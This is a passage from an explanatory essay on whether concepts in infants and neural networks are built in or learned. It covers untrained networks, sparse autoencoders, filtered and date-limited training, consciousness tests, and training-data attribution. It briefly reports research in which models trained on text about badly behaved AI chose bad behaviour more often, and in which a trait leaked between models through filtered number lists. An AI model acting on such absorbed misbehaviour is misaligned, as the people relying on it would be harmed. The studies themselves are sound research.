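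Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Laboratories agreed on the procedure and analysis in advance, and 37 of them, on five continents, tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of these, 567 provided usable data. Among the babies who saw one character help or hinder another, 49.34 percent chose the helper. In a control condition, the characters pushed an object with no goal of its own, and 55.85 percent of babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

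Roughly 300 babies were in the condition with helpers, so the 95 percent range for the true rate is about 44 to 55 percent. That rules out a true rate of two in three for this procedure, but babies might still show a preference in other procedures. These babies watched videos instead of a live puppet show, for example, and babies may take less interest in characters on a screen. The laboratories also left out 44 percent of the babies they tested, for reasons such as fussiness or mistakes in the procedure, and those babies might have chosen differently.

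Even the original result would not have shown that the preference was innate, because six-month-olds have been helped by other people since birth. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom did not test newborns for comparison. After the larger study, the hill experiment does not yet show a reliable preference whose origin needs explaining.

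## Testing untrained networks and withholding training data

Researchers can save a checkpoint of a neural network before training starts and look for the representation there. They can also train some copies on all the data and others without one part of it, so that any difference between the copies comes from that part or from chance. Training more copies from different random weights shows how much chance contributes. Researchers can't run these tests on babies, because every baby has had some experience and none can be raised a second time without faces.

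These experiments require control of all the training data and enough money to train a network several times, so most use models far smaller than those behind widely used chatbots.

### Number and faces in untrained vision networks

The best-known tests of untrained networks date from 2019 to 2021. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019), Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units tuned to number. Such a unit might respond most to eight dots and less to six or ten. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues removed the effect of training by randomly shuffling the weights in each layer's filters in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They still found number-tuned units, and published their full report in 2021.

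It traced the tuning to a combination of units whose responses rise with the number of dots and units whose responses fall. Suppose, as an illustration, that a unit adds one input that grows with the logarithm of the number of dots $n$ to another that falls in proportion to $n$:

$$r(n)=\ln n-\frac{n}{8}$$

A random network can easily contain a unit that responds most strongly to exactly eight dots. More dots mean more edges and usually more bright area, so the responses of even random filters will often rise or fall as the number of dots grows.

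*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) challenged the statistics behind Nasr and colleagues' 2019 result. Nasr and colleagues had counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied reliably with number but not with the style of the dots, such as their size and spacing. They used seven images for each combination of number and style, and 9.6 percent of the network's 37,632 units qualified. Zhang and Wu found that about 2 percent qualified with 20 images per combination, and none with 80. In an untrained network, the percentage also fell from an initial 12.8 percent. They concluded that the original network had no number sense.

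That conclusion is too strong. About 1 percent of the units would pass the test for number by chance, and nearly ten times as many qualified. The weaker part of the definition is the requirement that style make no reliable difference, because almost any effect of style can be detected with enough images, including small ones that are missed with few. The shrinking percentage therefore shows that hardly any unit responds to number alone, but units that also respond to style can still carry information about number.

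Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, trained a simple classifier on the activity of a whole layer of units to identify which of two pictures had more dots. It was right 84.5 percent of the time with an untrained AlexNet and 85.4 percent with an AlexNet trained on natural images. They also tested whether the classifier could choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots when that picture had fewer white dots, as with 4 of 6 against 6 of 12. It scored 49.9 percent with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6 percent with the trained one.

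In all 12 models that Cho and colleagues examined, training increased the separation between the direction in which activity changed with number and the direction in which it changed with proportion. The separation also appeared in networks trained without category labels and in networks trained on synthetic images instead of natural ones. A rough sensitivity to number therefore seems to be built in, while much of the ability to distinguish number from proportion comes from training on structured images, even when the network isn't taught about quantities.

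Even the score of 84.5 percent is not due entirely to the untrained network, because the classifier learned from labelled examples. The random layers produce activity from which a learner can easily extract number, but this falls short of having a concept of number.

The findings about faces are more contested. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested 100 AlexNets with random weights. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last filter layer responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. This selectivity held for new faces from other collections. But the networks also had units selective for 39 of 1,000 ordinary object categories, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower, which suggests that selective units alone are not evidence of a built-in concept. Baek and colleagues found more selective units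 for categories whose pictures produced similar activity in the untrained network, and suggest that faces are such a category because they have a simple layout.

They then trained the networks on different sets of pictures, much as other researchers had raised monkeys without letting them see faces. Selectivity for faces fell in networks trained on 500 categories with no recognisable faces, and rose in networks trained with extra pictures of faces. It also fell after training on the standard collection, which contains faces but has no category for them. Exposure to faces was apparently not enough to preserve the selectivity when the training objective did not require the network to distinguish faces from other things.

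*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) contradicts the result for untrained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty required a much larger difference between faces and every other category. None of their 20 untrained networks had units that met the standard for faces, bodies and scenes, while trained networks reliably did. Some units in the untrained networks met a looser standard, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to new pictures. The two teams used different pictures as well as different standards, so it is hard to say why the preferences carried over in only one study. A strict standard can also miss weak preferences like those newborns may have.

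Dipani and Ratan Murty warn that two systems can both be "face-selective" and still represent faces differently. The face areas of different people respond to individual pictures in almost the same way, with a typical correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The face-selective units of even the best trained model fell short of that by 0.32. Finding a preference for faces before training therefore does not show that the finished representation was already there.

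### Features found in random language models

Single units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for concepts. Researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the amounts $z_j$ are zero. If one direction is used whenever the text mentions bread, researchers call it a bread feature. They usually have a language model write and check such descriptions. It reads passages in which a feature is active, describes what they have in common, and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. A good score means that these predictions are accurate.

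In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of them with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. They also replaced the numbers that represent each token in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token occurred. The scores then fell to about the level of chance.

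Finding a feature for bread in a transformer with random weights could mean that the concept is built into the network, that the structure is in the input, or that the measuring tool creates the feature.

We can rule out a built-in concept of bread. The random weights were fixed before the model processed any text, and nothing about them refers to bread. If we swapped the numbers that stand for "bread" and "granite" before feeding in the text, the same network would have a granite feature where it now has a bread feature.

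The input explains a good deal. Every occurrence of "bread" enters the model as the same list of numbers, and random layers transform that list without erasing what distinguishes it from others. This is why scores collapsed when the numbers changed at every occurrence. It also predicts that features in random models should follow single tokens, which Heap and colleagues checked with a measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread:

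$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $i$. A feature that is active only for "bread" has $H=0$, and one divided equally between eight tokens has $H=3$. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

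The architecture may also contribute. In small experiments with artificial data and word lists, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could make its input easier to rewrite in a few terms. They leave open how much of the result comes from this effect and how much from the text. They also cite work on chess where sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. This is probably because no single symbol in the record of a game marks, for example, a knight attacking two pieces at once, so a network has to compute it.

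Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the measuring tool in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the directions $d_j$ had to stay close to random starting values. Versions with such restrictions nearly matched fully trained ones on the automatic descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them at changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

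Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variation but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. An autoencoder can therefore describe activity fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

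Heap and colleagues varied the model, Korznikov and colleagues varied the tool, and the usual scores hardly changed in either case. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a concept. Better evidence would be a feature that is active for many different words on one subject, is missing from the random version of the same model, and changes the model's behaviour as expected when someone alters it. These results do not show that trained models lack concepts, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this.

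### Preferences that come with the architecture

A network can also have a built-in inductive bias without any built-in representation, because its architecture and objective make some patterns easier to learn than others. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias. They rewrote a large collection of English text according to rules that no human language is thought to use, and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and one put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb.

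If the rule is reversible, a difference in learning shows something about the learner. Let $X$ be an English sentence and $f(X)$ its rewritten form. When every sentence has its own rewritten form, so that nothing is lost,

$$H(f(X))=H(X)$$

where $H$ now measures how unpredictable the sentences are to a perfect predictor. Such a predictor would do equally well on both languages, so if GPT-2 does worse on the rewritten one, its own biases are responsible. Random shuffling is different, because it makes the text less predictable for every learner.

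Bowers and Mitchell interpret the results as showing that only two of the impossible languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 experiment, reply that all of them were harder, and that they had attributed the difference to biases that suit language.

Later experiments suggest that English may have been a favourable case. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested twelve languages. GPT-2 usually learned each real language better than altered versions of the same language, but its results did not cleanly separate real languages in general from impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used a wider set of languages and alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original. The architecture therefore seems to have a weak bias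 towards the patterns of real languages, and this bias depends on the language and the alteration.

It is unclear whether people would pass this test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. But adults already know a language, so their performance is weak evidence about what children could learn as a first language.

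### Installing a preference by earlier training

Engineers can also give a network a bias that its architecture lacks. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with a Bayesian learner with an explicit preference for certain kinds of artificial language. They generated many languages according to this preference and trained a neural network to learn each one from a few examples. Afterwards the network could learn new artificial languages from little data, as the Bayesian learner could, and could also learn from ordinary English sentences.

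The method is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, and changes only the starting weights $\theta$. One step of it looks like this:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,L_f\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_f(\theta)\big)$$

$L_f$ is the network's error on one task $f$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the steps. The expression in the large brackets gives the weights after one step of ordinary learning on that task. The program then adjusts the *starting* weights so that this step would have led to a lower error, and repeats the process with other tasks.

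Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, compared random and meta-learned starting weights on a very simple task, producing sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". They scored each network from 0 to 1 on how well its sequences matched the intended ones. Transformers with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five updates, each on 100 examples, while those with meta-learned starting weights scored 1.00 after a single update.

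They also trained copies of a meta-learned network to alternate between 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 2 and 5. Adding the weights of the first two networks and subtracting those of the third produced a network that alternated between 1 and 6, which none of them had been trained to do. The bias apparently works partly through starting weights that let the network learn each of the two numbers separately. This arithmetic worked much less reliably with networks that had random or ordinary pretrained starting weights.

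What counts as built in depends on the starting point we choose, as it did for the language model adapted to medical questions. The alternating pattern is built in relative to the final update, in which the network learns only the numbers 5 and 42, but it is learned relative to the random weights before meta-learning, since the network acquired it from many other sequences. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a pretrained language model can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. Testing an untrained architecture therefore tells us little about what a pretrained model will bring to its next task, and researchers who call a bias "built in" need to say which checkpoint they mean.

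### Removing the examples

Filtered training is the closest counterpart of a deprivation study. Researchers remove every example of a phenomenon from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test whether it learns the phenomenon anyway. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) tried this with a rare English construction in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days" but not "a five beautiful days". The construction is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and "five days" is plural. It occurred in roughly one in 5,000 sentences in Misra and Mahowald's 100-million-word collection.

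Misra and Mahowald removed sentences with phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and trained new models. These models still preferred the correct form to versions with the words in the wrong order or with a word missing, although they did less well than models that had seen examples. The models could therefore learn the construction without examples, but that does not mean it was built in. When Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", the models learned it less well. "A few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and a model can extend that pattern to "a beautiful five days". In the terms used for the winged horse, the model composed the construction partly from patterns it had absorbed.

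In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025) used the same method to find the source of a word-order preference. English speakers can say "gave the teacher a book" or "gave a book to the teacher", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Models learned this tendency even when the sentences about giving offered no evidence for it. The team then rearranged sentences throughout the data to change how length affected word order in general. They found that the models' preference in sentences about giving could come from this general pattern, so removing only the direct examples would have made a learned preference look innate.

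Filtering works much better on facts that cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models had little of this knowledge but were otherwise about as capable as models trained on unfiltered data. They learned the knowledge slowly when trained further on the missing material. They could still use the facts when a prompt supplied them, so filtering had removed the information but left the general abilities needed to understand it.

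### How the missing material gets back in

Many filters search for words, so they can miss text that conveys a subject without its usual words. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model on the distances between known cities and a place identified only by a number. The training examples never named the place, but the model could afterwards identify it as Paris. A filter that removed every sentence about the unnamed place containing the word "Paris" would have removed nothing.

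Material can also leak through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything but numbers from the lists and trained a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect depended on both models starting from the same point, so the lists apparently carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a coded message about owls. Training on text written by another model therefore risks importing what the filter was supposed to exclude.

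Even a very good filter is inadequate for some purposes when the collection is very large. If a collection of 15 trillion tokens mentions a concept once in every million tokens, it contains 15 million mentions, and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of them leaves 15,000. Misra and Mahowald could check their small collection for one grammatical pattern, but nobody could check 15 trillion tokens for every hint of an idea.

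A positive result from filtered training is therefore convincing only if the researchers have also looked for indirect routes. The best way is to remove the suspected sources one at a time, as Misra and Mahowald did with "a few days", and see whether performance falls. A fall shows that the removed source was part of the origin. Otherwise that source can be excluded, though others may remain.

### Models that stop at a date

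Training a model only on text from before a certain year withholds many later ideas at once. In late 2025 a group at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The group wanted historians to be able to question a model without hindsight, such as one trained on nothing about the First World War. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of invention in which a model is given a cut-off date of 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

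Filtering training data by date is easier than filtering it by concept, but later information can still leak in. Old books have modern introductions, libraries add notes to their scans, and some documents carry the wrong date. Talkie, a 2026 model trained on English text from before 1931, still picked up some information about later events, according to its developers. Developers may also use a current model to teach a model trained on old text to hold a conversation, which can pass on information from after the cutoff date.

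Even a training set with no text from after 1911 would contain much of what led to general relativity. By the end of that year, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had argued that gravity bends light. The geometry he would need was more than fifty years old. A model that proposed curved space when asked about gravity would have made part of the step, and its invention should be judged by how much it added to what was already in print. Producing the equations that relate curvature to matter would be much better evidence of invention than using the phrase "curved space".

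Another difficulty is that the people running the test know the answer. Their questions may hint at it, and if they collect thousands of attempts, they may pick out the one that resembles Einstein's theory. They could reduce this risk by fixing the questions in advance and leaving the choice of the most promising theory to judges who, like physicists in 1911, do not know which one was later accepted.

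Failure would be much weaker evidence than success. Little digitised text from before 1911 exists by current standards, so a model trained on it might be too weak to do the mathematics. Comparing it with an equally large model trained on the same amount of modern text would help to show whether it failed because it lacked an idea or because it lacked ability in general.

### A test for consciousness that depends on origin

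The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using the origin of a concept as evidence that an AI system is conscious. She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner introduced the AI Consciousness Test in 2017, and she developed it in *Artificial You* (2019). An examiner tests whether the system can understand ideas that people seem to grasp through their own experience, such as surviving the death of the body or waking up in somebody else's. In harder versions, the examiner asks the system to discuss consciousness as a philosopher would, or looks for signs that it has come up with such ideas unprompted.

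An ordinary language model could pass Schneider's test for consciousness by repeating what people have written, so she requires that the system not be exposed to human talk about consciousness beforehand. If the system then produces the concept, it cannot have absorbed it from people, and she thinks the most natural explanation is that it has experiences of its own. She treats passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness but does not treat failure as evidence against it, since many conscious animals would fail.

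In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a milder version in which researchers train a system on data that never mention consciousness, then describe consciousness to it and see whether it recognises the description from its own case. This is easier to pass than Schneider's hardest version because the system does not have to invent the concept. But the test itself gives the system the concept, much as a dummy with a red belly might teach an inexperienced stickleback what it was supposed to know already.

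There is good reason to worry that a model's descriptions of itself are absorbed from its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models with 6.9 billion weights were trained on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose bad behaviour more often, and extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 to 9 percent. The experiment tested behaviour, not consciousness, but it shows that training text about AI can influence how a model acts.

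Filtering out talk of consciousness would be exceptionally hard. Deleting "consciousness", "soul" and "experience" would leave novels in which people dream, pretend to be in pain, or wonder what someone else is feeling. Removing those too would take out much of ordinary language, and the model needs enough language to understand the questions. If models trained on filtered text can work out "a beautiful five days" from "a few days", they might well work out the idea of an inner life from sentences such as "she looked calm, but she was frightened".

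David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raise a different objection in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021), which they call the audience problem. People want such a test because they doubt that a machine built the wrong way could be conscious, however well it behaves. But the same doubt gives them reason to think that the machine could pass the test without being conscious. People who already accept intelligent behaviour as good evidence may be persuaded, but they needed the test less. Udell and Schwitzgebel still consider the proposal progress, since it could help theorists with suitable views, perhaps together with other tests.

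Their objection would stand even if the filter were perfect. The test would then show that the system did not absorb the concept from people, but the system could still have composed it from facts about itself. A program that knows it can be copied to another computer has an ordinary reason to think that it could survive the destruction of the first one, or continue in a different robot. A system that tracks errors in its own sensors needs some way to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Either system could therefore say things about minds and bodies that sound like reports of experience, and the examiner would have to find out how it arrived at them.

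## Tracing a model's concepts through its training

Researchers can investigate how a model came to produce an output by examining the record of its training. A developer has the text the model learned from, the order in which the model processed it and often a series of checkpoints. No such record exists for a person. Using the record doesn't require retraining the model without some of its data, so it can help with models that are too expensive to train twice. But the record contains everything the model processed, and only some of that affected any given output.

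### Searching for the same words

The simplest approach is to look for the model's words in its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, did this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. The largest of the three models they covered learned from 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Their system keeps the whole collection in a sorted index, a little like the index of a book, and takes about four and a half seconds to check an average response:

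1. It finds the longest passages in the response that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every twenty tokens of the response.
3. For each of these it retrieves up to ten documents that contain the passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole conversation.

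The system judges how unusual a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. For a phrase of four words that each make up one percent of all text, the product is one in 100 million. If words occurred at random, that phrase would turn up about 46,000 times in 4.6 trillion tokens. A phrase of two words that each occur once in a million tokens would turn up only four or five times, so a match for the shorter phrase is more informative.

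When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the system traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When the model solved a competition problem, its calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210) also appeared word for word in the training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a training document that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause it. OLMo could have learned the phrase about an adventure from another story, or put it together from ordinary English. The line about choosing four things from ten would match whether OLMo remembered it or worked it out, because anyone who applies the formula correctly writes the same line. The extra grace note in George Harrison's song was better evidence of copying because a songwriter would be less likely to arrive at it independently.

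A model can copy an idea in different words, so finding no match is not evidence of invention either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match with the original. In passages longer than 15 tokens, this left OLMoTrace with short fragments that many programs share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

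The search also works better on some parts of a response than on others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgments by an OLMo model. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent were in its explanation and about 1 percent were in the decision. The model could still have learned its decisions from training text, because a verdict such as "wrong" is very short and could be absorbed from thousands of documents that share no distinctive phrase.

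### Estimating what one example changed

To test whether a model would have behaved differently without a particular example, we could train it again without that example. But nobody can train a large model billions of times to test every document. *Influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, approximate the effect of removing an example by considering a smaller change. They estimate how the final weights, and therefore the output, would have changed if the example had counted slightly more during training.

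The formula is

$$I_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the finished weights, $L(x,\theta^*)$ is the model's error on the training example $x$, and $f$ is the quantity we want to explain, such as the probability of an answer. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the error on $x$ would change if each weight increased slightly, and the minus sign reverses this to give a change in the weights that reduces the error. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average error on all the training data curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise that average error. The last factor, $\nabla f$, converts the change in the weights into a change in $f$.

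A model with a single weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose it predicts the price of $x$ kilos of apples as $wx$, and learns from three receipts: one kilo for £1, one kilo for £3, and two kilos for £4. Its error on a receipt with price $y$ is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The average error is smallest at $w=2$, so the model predicts £6 for three kilos. To find the influence of the £3 receipt on that prediction, we need three numbers:

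- The gradient of the error on this receipt is $x(wx-y)=1\times(2-3)=-1$.
- The Hessian is the average of $x^2$ over the receipts, $(1+1+4)/3=2$.
- The prediction for three kilos changes by 3 for each unit of $w$, so $\nabla f=3$.

The influence is therefore $-3\times\tfrac12\times(-1)=1.5$. Each receipt makes up a third of the average, so removing this one should lower the prediction by a third of 1.5, to £5.50. If we remove it and retrain, $w$ becomes 1.8 and the prediction is £5.40. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is exact only for very small changes, and removing one of three receipts is not a small change.

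The receipt for two kilos has no influence, because the finished model already predicts it perfectly and removing it leaves $w$ at 2. Yet a model trained on that receipt alone would have learned the right price. Influence measures the difference an example makes *given all the others*, rather than what the model could have learned from it alone. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from the ten together.

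For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and stores a compressed version of the Hessian for each. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop training a language model well before that.

### Facts and procedures

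Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. The models are now old, but the design is still a good example of the method. They tested two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. One factual question asked for the name and height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. Scoring all the training data for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model did, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

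For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because Ruis and colleagues found steps of the answer in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

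Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. The 100 most influential documents included some that explain how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. These documents give the formula $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$, which works for any pair of points. Most factual questions had no such documents in common.

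These results suggest that the models absorbed the answers to many of the factual questions. For the slopes, they seem to have absorbed a procedure and applied it to compose each answer. The main doubt is that the sample may have missed a few decisive documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern. They also found that some of the similarity between questions came from the layout of the steps. They scored only the text from the first stage of training, not the later examples that taught the models to follow instructions.

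### How far attribution can be trusted

Later tests have been less encouraging about finding individual sources. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods on several practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when nobody knows for certain where a model learned something. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching a model made-up facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns the value v2. The model could have learned these facts only from the researchers' own documents.

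A method called TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10 percent when there were 50. Over the same change, the recovery rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's rate almost to zero. An ordinary word search did well throughout because each made-up function had a name that occurred nowhere else.

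Part of the problem resembles the receipt for two kilos. The usual training error for a language model is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compared its gradient with that of a different measure, the negative log-odds:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model has learned a fact so well that $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient. The words that taught the fact therefore hardly count compared with words that the model still predicts badly. Using the log-odds gradient and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. The log-odds gradient also helped on an existing test of real facts.

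This large improvement comes from what looks like a technical detail, so two competent researchers could reach different verdicts about the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. That would matter in a dispute over who deserves credit or payment for a model's output.

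Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used filtered training to test attribution methods. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a grammatical pattern, and kept the test sentences that only the model trained on all the data got right. The removed sentences must have mattered for those results, so a good attribution method should rank them highly. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern. For words such as "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", the highest share was 30 percent.

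Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it might help a model learn that "himself" should agree with "boy". It is therefore hard to tell a wrong attribution from an indirect source. The same difficulty arose when other models learned "a beautiful five days" partly from "a few days".

Facts were harder to trace than grammar. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both things that a fact connects, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned just one. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out the sentences that mentioned both things, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model could evidently get many answers without those sentences, perhaps by guessing from related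 facts or favouring common answers. So even a plain fact, which seems the clearest case of something absorbed from training data, may be partly inferred.

These models were small, and each was trained only once, even though influence estimates can vary between training runs. The findings of Ruis and colleagues are less vulnerable to such errors than a claim about a single document, because they rest on patterns across millions of documents. For now, attribution works better for identifying the kind of text a model relied on than for finding the source of a particular sentence.

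### Dating a feature

Checkpoints can show when a model acquired a representation, even if nobody can identify the text it came from. Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but the dictionaries would not correspond, and feature 500 in one might have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. A *crosscoder* solves this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together:

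$$x^{(c)}\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j^{(c)}$$

Here $x^{(c)}$ is the model's activity at checkpoint $c$. Each feature $j$ has the same amount $z_j$ at every checkpoint but a separate direction $d_j^{(c)}$ for each. If a feature does not yet exist at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there almost to zero. The length of $d_j^{(c)}$ therefore shows roughly when the feature appears and how strong it becomes.

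Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Some features were already present in the random network before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128 of 143,000, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Even features that lasted through that point ended up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A feature found before training may therefore be very different from the one the finished model uses.

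The order in which features appear can also be evidence of composition. A model that has read "Deep Blue" once can predict "Blue" when "Deep" appears again. To do this, it must find the word that followed "Deep" the first time, which is much easier if it has already recorded which word came before each word. Features that respond to the previous word appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features for this kind of copying mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order alone would not show composition, but earlier research had found that the copying mechanism uses the record of previous words. In general, more complex features have only a weak tendency to reach their greatest strength later. Among 100 features, the correlation between complexity and the time of greatest strength was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

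Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when features begin to affect a model's behavior. They estimated how much worse a model would be at choosing between a singular and a plural verb if each feature were switched off, and compared the results across checkpoints. One Pythia model's accuracy rose from chance to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, the model relied partly on a feature for the single word "woman". By 4 billion, it used a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". A feature for prepositions became important only later, although the model's accuracy had hardly changed since then.

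The crosscoder shows that the representations behind the model's verb agreement kept changing after 4 billion tokens, although its answers alone would suggest that it had finished learning agreement by then. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) makes a related distinction, reporting that what a feature responds to settles early, while its effect on the model's predictions keeps changing through much of training. A model may therefore become able to recognise something at one point in training and only later use this in the way the finished model does.

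The dates at which features form are approximate. People label the features by reading the passages that activate them, which leaves room for judgment, and Bayazit and colleagues point out that the results depend on which checkpoints one compares. A date also does little to identify the training text that produced a feature. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, so a feature that forms between steps 1,000 and 5,000 forms over some 8 billion tokens.

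### Addition on a clock face

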